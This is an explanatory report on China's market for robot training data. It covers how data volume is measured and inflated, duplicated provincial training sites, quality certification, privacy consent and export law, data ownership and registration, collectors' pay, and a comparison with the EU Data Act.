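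Storage size is a particularly poor measure of how much robot data a company has. A company that never compressed its video could report about 180 times as much data as one that did, even if both recorded the same amount.

Recorded hours are harder to inflate, but counting them gives collectors a reason to repeat the same setup. Suppose a collector records 50 attempts at a 20-second task, then spends five minutes changing the table and objects. The recording takes 1,000 seconds and the change takes 300, so only 77% of the working time counts. A collector who never changes the setup reports 30% more hours for the same working time.

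Varied recordings would probably be more useful, as Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest, but a manager who has to record a target number of hours has a reason to choose repetitive ones.

The June plan includes content diversity among its quality criteria. A request for first-person video in Beijing's June list also covers variety and repetition, as well as rules for excluding recordings. This suggests that some buyers want varied data, but it doesn't show that sellers have changed what they record. A buyer could go further and pay for at most 50 attempts with each combination of object and place, so that a seller would lose money by recording the same cup all week.

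### Similar sites in different provinces

A province that pays for a training ground gets jobs and a chance to attract robot companies, even if the recordings duplicate those from another province. The country gains much less from a tenth site that records towel folding. CAICT has found that many sites repeat the same tasks. If ten provinces each spent 50 million yuan on a similar site, much of the 500 million yuan would go to recordings that one or two sites could have supplied.

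The warning that the NDA dropped was about data-labelling zones, not training grounds, but the temptation to duplicate projects applies to both. Without the warning, provincial officials have less to cite when refusing a popular project, though its removal doesn't mean that the agency welcomes duplication. In August, the NDA announced data-labelling pilots in 32 more cities.

A standard could even make the sites more alike. If a rating scheme gave points for having a kitchen, a shop and an assembly line, managers would build all three. A better scheme would give points for tasks and objects that few other sites have recorded.

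The national catalogue offers some protection against duplicate sites, because officials could search it before they approve a new one. Each entry would have to describe the tasks, objects and type of robot in some detail. Officials could not tell from a title such as "household robot data" that a dataset covers only towels, but companies that treat their methods as trade secrets may prefer vague titles. The platform is also new, and there seems to be no published evidence that it has prevented a duplicate site.

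### Certificates and useful data

Certificates are attractive because the people who rely on them often can't test the data themselves. For example, the June plan encourages loans secured on datasets, but a bank is unlikely to have a robot to test the data on. If a certificate covers only files and labels, 10,000 error-free recordings of the same cup could pass and help secure a loan.

The NDA's approach combines checks on the data with feedback from models that use the data. This is right in principle and fits the definition of a high-quality dataset. But people probably haven't trained and compared models for each of the 120,000 datasets in the official count.

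National recognition brings a further risk. A batch with 2% faulty episodes has about a 5% chance of passing the 149-episode check. If the seller sends it to ten laboratories that each draw their own sample, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%

A seller could then submit the same data to several laboratories until one passed it, and that pass would count throughout the country. Using the same test everywhere would not prevent this, because the seller is relying on a lucky sample rather than a lenient laboratory. The laboratories would have to share failed results as well as passes, perhaps through the national platform.

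A buyer making a large purchase can afford to test the data on a robot. At 300 yuan an hour, 5,000 hours of recordings cost 1.5 million yuan. Training one policy with the new data and one without, then comparing them in about 13 hours of robot time, would probably add little to that cost. A public buyer could run this comparison on a sample before ordering the rest, and withhold part of the payment until the full dataset improves the robot's results. For an order of 20,000 yuan this would be excessive, and the buyer would have to rely on a file check and a few dozen robot attempts.

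## Privacy, ownership and access to recorded data

A recording of a household or factory task usually captures people and business secrets as well as movements. Chinese law requires consent for most training recordings of identifiable people, and permission to record doesn't automatically cover training a robot or selling the file. Several parties can claim rights to the same recording, and China's planned register of data rights can list their claims but can't settle disputes between them. A common format also wouldn't remove companies' commercial reasons for keeping data private.

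### What a camera picks up besides the task

Daniel Wang paid 149 yuan for an X Square robot to visit his Beijing flat for three hours, according to the technology news site Rest of World. The robot folded about three pieces of clothing in an hour and spent another hour arranging shoes. A human housekeeper did most of the chores, because the robot was there mainly to collect training data. Wang said he was comfortable showing his home, but he could not consent for the housekeeper, whom the robot may well have recorded.

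Recordings of a home can reveal its layout and the family's possessions, religious habits and health, as the Han Kun lawyers 陈, 原 and 李 (2026) point out in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（二）*. In a shop, the camera may also film customers and a payment screen. Factory recordings can reveal process recipes, equipment limits and the pace of production, according to 韦 and colleagues.

Some buyers want this extra information. One entry in Beijing's June list of dataset requests is for first-person video with the original sound and labels describing the person. Another, for garment work, includes the cause of any rework, electrical signals from the worker's muscles and a grade for the worker's skill. The garment entry also includes requirements for privacy and trade secrets. Managers could use such data to rank staff as well as to teach robots to sew.

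### When a company needs consent

The main law is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Unlike European law, it has no general exception for a company's "legitimate interests", so consent is the most likely legal basis for training recordings. For some uses it requires separate consent, meaning agreement to that particular use and not just to a general form.

| Situation | What the law requires | Articles |
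|---|---|---|
| Recording an identifiable person for training | Informed, voluntary consent, and new consent if the purpose changes | 13, 14 |
| Using sensitive information, such as biometrics or health | A specific purpose, real necessity and separate consent | 28, 29 |
| Recording a child under 14 | A parent's or guardian's consent | 31 |
| Giving the recording to another company for its own use | Naming the recipient and getting separate consent | 23 |
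| Installing a camera in a public place | Use for public security only, unless the person gives separate consent | 26 |
| A person withdraws consent | Deletion, or an end to most uses if deletion is technically difficult | 15, 47 |

If a robot films a toddler to avoid bumping into her and a company later trains a policy on the image, the company is using it for a new purpose. 陈 and colleagues warn that ticking a box to allow "improving the product" usually doesn't cover unlimited training. They also note that an ordinary picture of a face is not automatically biometric information, but extracting facial features from it to recognise someone probably makes it biometric.

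Stricter rules apply to robots that offer continuing emotional companionship. Since 15 July 2026, providers of these robots have needed separate consent before training a model on sensitive information from users' interactions.

Shops and workplaces are the hardest cases. If Article 26 applies to a robot's camera, a company that wants to train on film of a shop would need separate consent from every recognisable customer, which is impractical. An employer can handle some staff information without consent where personnel management requires it, but selling film of a worker's hands to a robot company is hard to justify on that ground. The worker's consent also may not be voluntary if the person handing out the cameras assigns shifts.

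### Hiding a face is not always enough

The law does not cover anonymised information. Under Article 73, information is anonymised only if nobody can identify the person from it and nobody can reverse the anonymisation. Information that identifies someone only in combination with other records is de-identified, and the law still applies to it.

One buyer in Beijing's June list requires sellers to mask faces and private areas. If a company blurs the face of Gao Bo, the mother in Shandong who films her housework, the video may still include her voice and show her kitchen, and the company's payment records may link the file to her. Such a video is probably de-identified at best. Removing the sound would help, but a buyer who wants the original audio would reject the edited video.

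If Gao withdrew her consent, the company would have to find every copy of her recordings, including those it had cut into episodes and sold. Under the law, withdrawal does not invalidate earlier processing, so it is unclear whether the company would also have to retrain a policy trained on her recordings. A data standard could simplify the search by giving each episode a code for its consent record and a list of permitted uses. These fields would be much easier to add during recording than to reconstruct later.

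### Important data and export

China's Data Security Law adds duties for "important data". DLA Piper's *China's Free Trade Zone negative lists* (2026) describes this as data whose leak or misuse may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health or safety. The law firm calls the definition notoriously broad. A robot's map of a power station might qualify, but a video of someone folding towels is very unlikely to.

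Carmakers have more detailed rules than robot makers. Eight government bodies, including the NDA, issued a guide to exporting car data in January 2026. *行稳致远* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), also from Han Kun, explains that some earlier categories had no numerical thresholds and were not tied to business situations, which made it hard to export even low-risk data. There seems to be no equivalent guide for robots. National rules from 2024 offer some protection, because a company need not apply for an export assessment of important data unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important.

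Under the same 2024 rules, a company generally needs an official security assessment to export ordinary personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information on 10,000. Below those limits, it may still need a standard contract or certification. Articles 38 and 39 of the Personal Information Protection Law also require the company to use an approved export route and, if it relies on consent, to get separate consent for the export.

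JD.com's project in Suqian shows how quickly a company could reach these limits. Rest of World reports that the company wants 10 million hours of data within two years and plans eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. If 2% of the recordings each contained sensitive information about a different person, exporting them would exceed the limit of 10,000 people. There is no report that JD.com plans to export the recordings. 陈 and colleagues point out that letting an engineer abroad view recordings stored in China can count as export, even if the company sends no files.

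### Who can claim an episode

Suppose a worker sews a sleeve while wearing a camera from a data collection company. The company is recording for a robot maker, the factory allows the recording, and a city pays part of the cost. All five parties may believe they have some right to the recording.

| Claimant | Basis for the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Her personal information and skill | Her privacy rights don't give her a share of the sale price |
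| Factory | Its premises and production methods | It can't consent for the worker |
| Collection company | It made the recording | It may have worked only on the robot maker's instructions |
| Robot maker | It ordered the recording | Its contract may not cover training or resale |
| City | It paid a subsidy | Paying does not by itself give a right to use the data |

In the fifth part of their series, 陈, 原 and 李 (2026) argue that owning a site or building a robot doesn't automatically give someone the right to train on the data. They also consider a clause such as "the data belong to Party A" too vague, and say the parties should agree on who may train which models, mix the data with other sources, sell the result and keep using it after the contract ends.

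This is sensible advice, but it favours whoever drafts the contract. A robot maker can insist on broad training rights as a condition of sale, and a small factory may have no other supplier. Workers have even less bargaining power, though they can refuse or withdraw consent to the use of their personal information.

### What registration would settle

The NDA released trial guidelines for registering data property rights on 4 July 2026, according to USITO's *NDA released the Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)*, a notice from an American technology trade body in Beijing. The guidelines, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, separate three rights:

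- **holding:** keeping lawfully obtained data
- **use:** processing data, for example to improve production or create new data
- **operation:** selling, licensing or otherwise providing data to others

Registration is voluntary. The applicant submits a sample, a description and evidence of where the data came from. An approved registration body checks these and normally publishes the claim for five working days. If it finds no reason to refuse, it issues a certificate that usually lasts up to five years.

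The guidelines favour the robot maker in the sewing example. A party that causes data to be generated and contracts others to collect it can register all three rights. A company that only processes data for a client can't register any, unless the law or the contract provides otherwise. The factory might also claim the episode as data from its own production, because several parties can hold the same right to the same data. A person who lawfully generates data can register it too. This could help someone who films at home with her own phone, but her contract may give the rights to the buyer.

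The April draft said a party that had commissioned data could "obtain, copy, or transfer" it, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026). The final text mentions only a right to obtain it.

Registration would not settle a dispute over who owns the data. The registration body must refuse an application while ownership is in dispute. If someone objects later and the parties can't agree, they go to arbitration or court, where the certificate is evidence but a judge can still reject the holder's claim. The certificate also doesn't give anyone permission to use a worker's face or voice.

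The certificates could still make trade easier. A seller can use one as proof of its rights in a sale or a loan application, and firms that provide data-trading services must normally accept it without checking those rights again. Sellers can also register a digital fingerprint of the files, but this is optional, and without it the parties could argue about whether the certificate covers a particular recording.

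Lawyers disagree about how much a registration body should check. 张 (2025), a law professor at Wuhan University, argues in *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建* that the body should check only the form of an application and leave the substance to separate service providers. The NDA chose a stricter approach. Registration bodies must review the source of the data with reasonable care and are liable for the accuracy of the result. This should make certificates more trustworthy, but it would be difficult to check consent for thousands of home videos within the usual ten working days.

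China also has a separate scheme for registering data as intellectual property, so a robot company could hold two kinds of certificate for one dataset. Zhejiang province alone had issued more than 31,000 of the intellectual property certificates by April 2026, according to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone had registered robot data under the NDA's guidelines by early December.

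### Pay and conditions of the people who record

The best accounts of the work in China come from journalists' interviews and job advertisements, so they show what some people earn but not what is typical. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) reports that Longyu Big Data offers home-based collectors 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month. Nearly 60% of the company's team of about 100 are stay-at-home mothers working part-time. One mother of two records while her children sleep.

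Wang Yanan, a former food-delivery rider who records for another company, usually earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, or about 5,000 when tasks are scarce or difficult. He can record more than 200 clips a day at home and considers it a good job for a smaller Chinese city. The head of his company told Hu that many robot companies hire collectors through outsourcing firms. This could make it harder for collectors to find out who has their recordings.

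Gao earns 20 yuan an hour, about 7% to 20% of the price that sellers ask for an hour of data recorded without a robot. The seller also has to pay for equipment, checking and rejected recordings, so the rest isn't all profit. But a company can sell the same recording several times without raising Gao's hourly rate.

In Guangdong, two data suppliers told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of factories whose workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. One supplier said he pays factories for the data, though some owners still worry that the equipment will slow production. He also tells owners that trained robots will one day work in their factories, which the workers may not welcome. Rest of World does not mention extra pay for the workers.

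Evidence that workers are poorly informed is stronger in India. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation which found that factories were paid, but many workers did not fully know how companies would use the recordings. This doesn't prove that Chinese factories do the same, but the incentive is similar wherever factories are paid for recordings from cameras their workers wear.

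### Why companies keep data private

A common format makes data easier to share, but sharing it can still help a competitor. If a robot maker has spent a year teaching its robots to fold towels, a rival with its recordings could catch up much faster. A buyer could also copy the files, and the seller might never find out.

韦 and colleagues warn that a company with lawful access to many episodes from a factory could train a model on them and infer process settings or quality limits that the factory never meant to disclose. Blocking downloads would not prevent this, because this information could leak through the trained model. The contract would also have to limit how the company may use the model.

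The simplest way to encourage companies to share their data is to pay them for it. CAICT estimates that an hour of teleoperation costs 275 yuan, so a company charging 100 yuan for each hour of data would cover its cost with three buyers. It would still refuse to sell if it expected to lose more business to those buyers than they paid. Sales are therefore easier between companies in different markets, such as a maker of warehouse robots and a maker of kitchen robots.

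Companies could also pool their data. If ten companies each contributed 1,000 hours, each could train on 10,000. But a company that contributed nothing would still get 9,000 hours if the pool were open to it, so members would need to limit each company's access according to how much it contributed. A pool also offers little to the largest collectors. Another 9,000 hours would increase Maniformer's collection by less than 1%, so Maniformer would probably want money instead of data.

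The National Data Administration promotes "trusted data spaces", systems that let a data owner control who uses the data and for what, and that log each use. These could suit factories that don't want to hand over files. But if a worker agreed to let one company use her video, other companies still need her consent to train on it, even if they never see the original file.

Governments have the most direct influence where they pay for the recordings. In July, Guizhou province added embodied AI data collection to its big-data fund for the first time, according to China Electronics News (2026), which mentions no requirement to share the data. A province could require companies to license subsidised recordings to others at a fixed price after a year. This would give the company that made the recordings a head start, and others could then use data that public money helped produce. If the condition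 were too strict, however, companies with the best data would decline the subsidy, and the province would pay for recordings that nobody else wanted.

### Europe's approach

The European Union's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since September 2025. It gives the user of a connected product, such as a company that buys or rents a robot, a right to the data the product generates in use. The user can also ask the maker to pass the data to a third party. The maker can use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user. China's guidelines leave much more of these terms to negotiation.

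A European warehouse could therefore ask for its robots' logs and give them to another company to improve the warehouse's parcel sorting. The Act forbids the recipient from using the logs to develop a competing robot, but a company that sells only control software might be allowed to train on them. The Act also protects trade secrets and excludes much of the information that makers derive from the raw data. Wang would probably gain little from the Act if he lived in Berlin, because he bought a cleaning visit and did not own or rent the robot.

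European privacy law raises much the same questions as Chinese law. *Data protection and Physical AI*, an article by the law firm CMS, discusses what legal basis a company may have for processing sensor data and when it may reuse operational data for training. A European company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests as its legal basis, but it has to weigh them against the interests of the people recorded.

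Stan claims that Europe regulates access to machine data but has no programme producing it. The first part is broadly right. The second is plausible if it means a public network on the scale of China's 70 training grounds, but Europe does record some robot data. Stan mentions one company's robot "gyms" in Europe, and European laboratories helped to record DROID, a public collection of about 76,000 robot demonstrations. DROID contains roughly 350 hours of data, which is far smaller than the Chinese collections.

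In its Data Union Strategy of November 2025, the European Commission promised data labs to help companies obtain and prepare data for AI. Stan wrote in September 2026 that the labs did not yet exist, and it is unclear whether any had opened by December. The Commission had also proposed changes to the Data Act, but their outcome is unclear. Neither the Act nor a lab that only prepares existing data would fund new recordings, such as 10,000 repetitions of a person putting a cup on a shelf, so Europe would still need companies or public funders willing to buy them.
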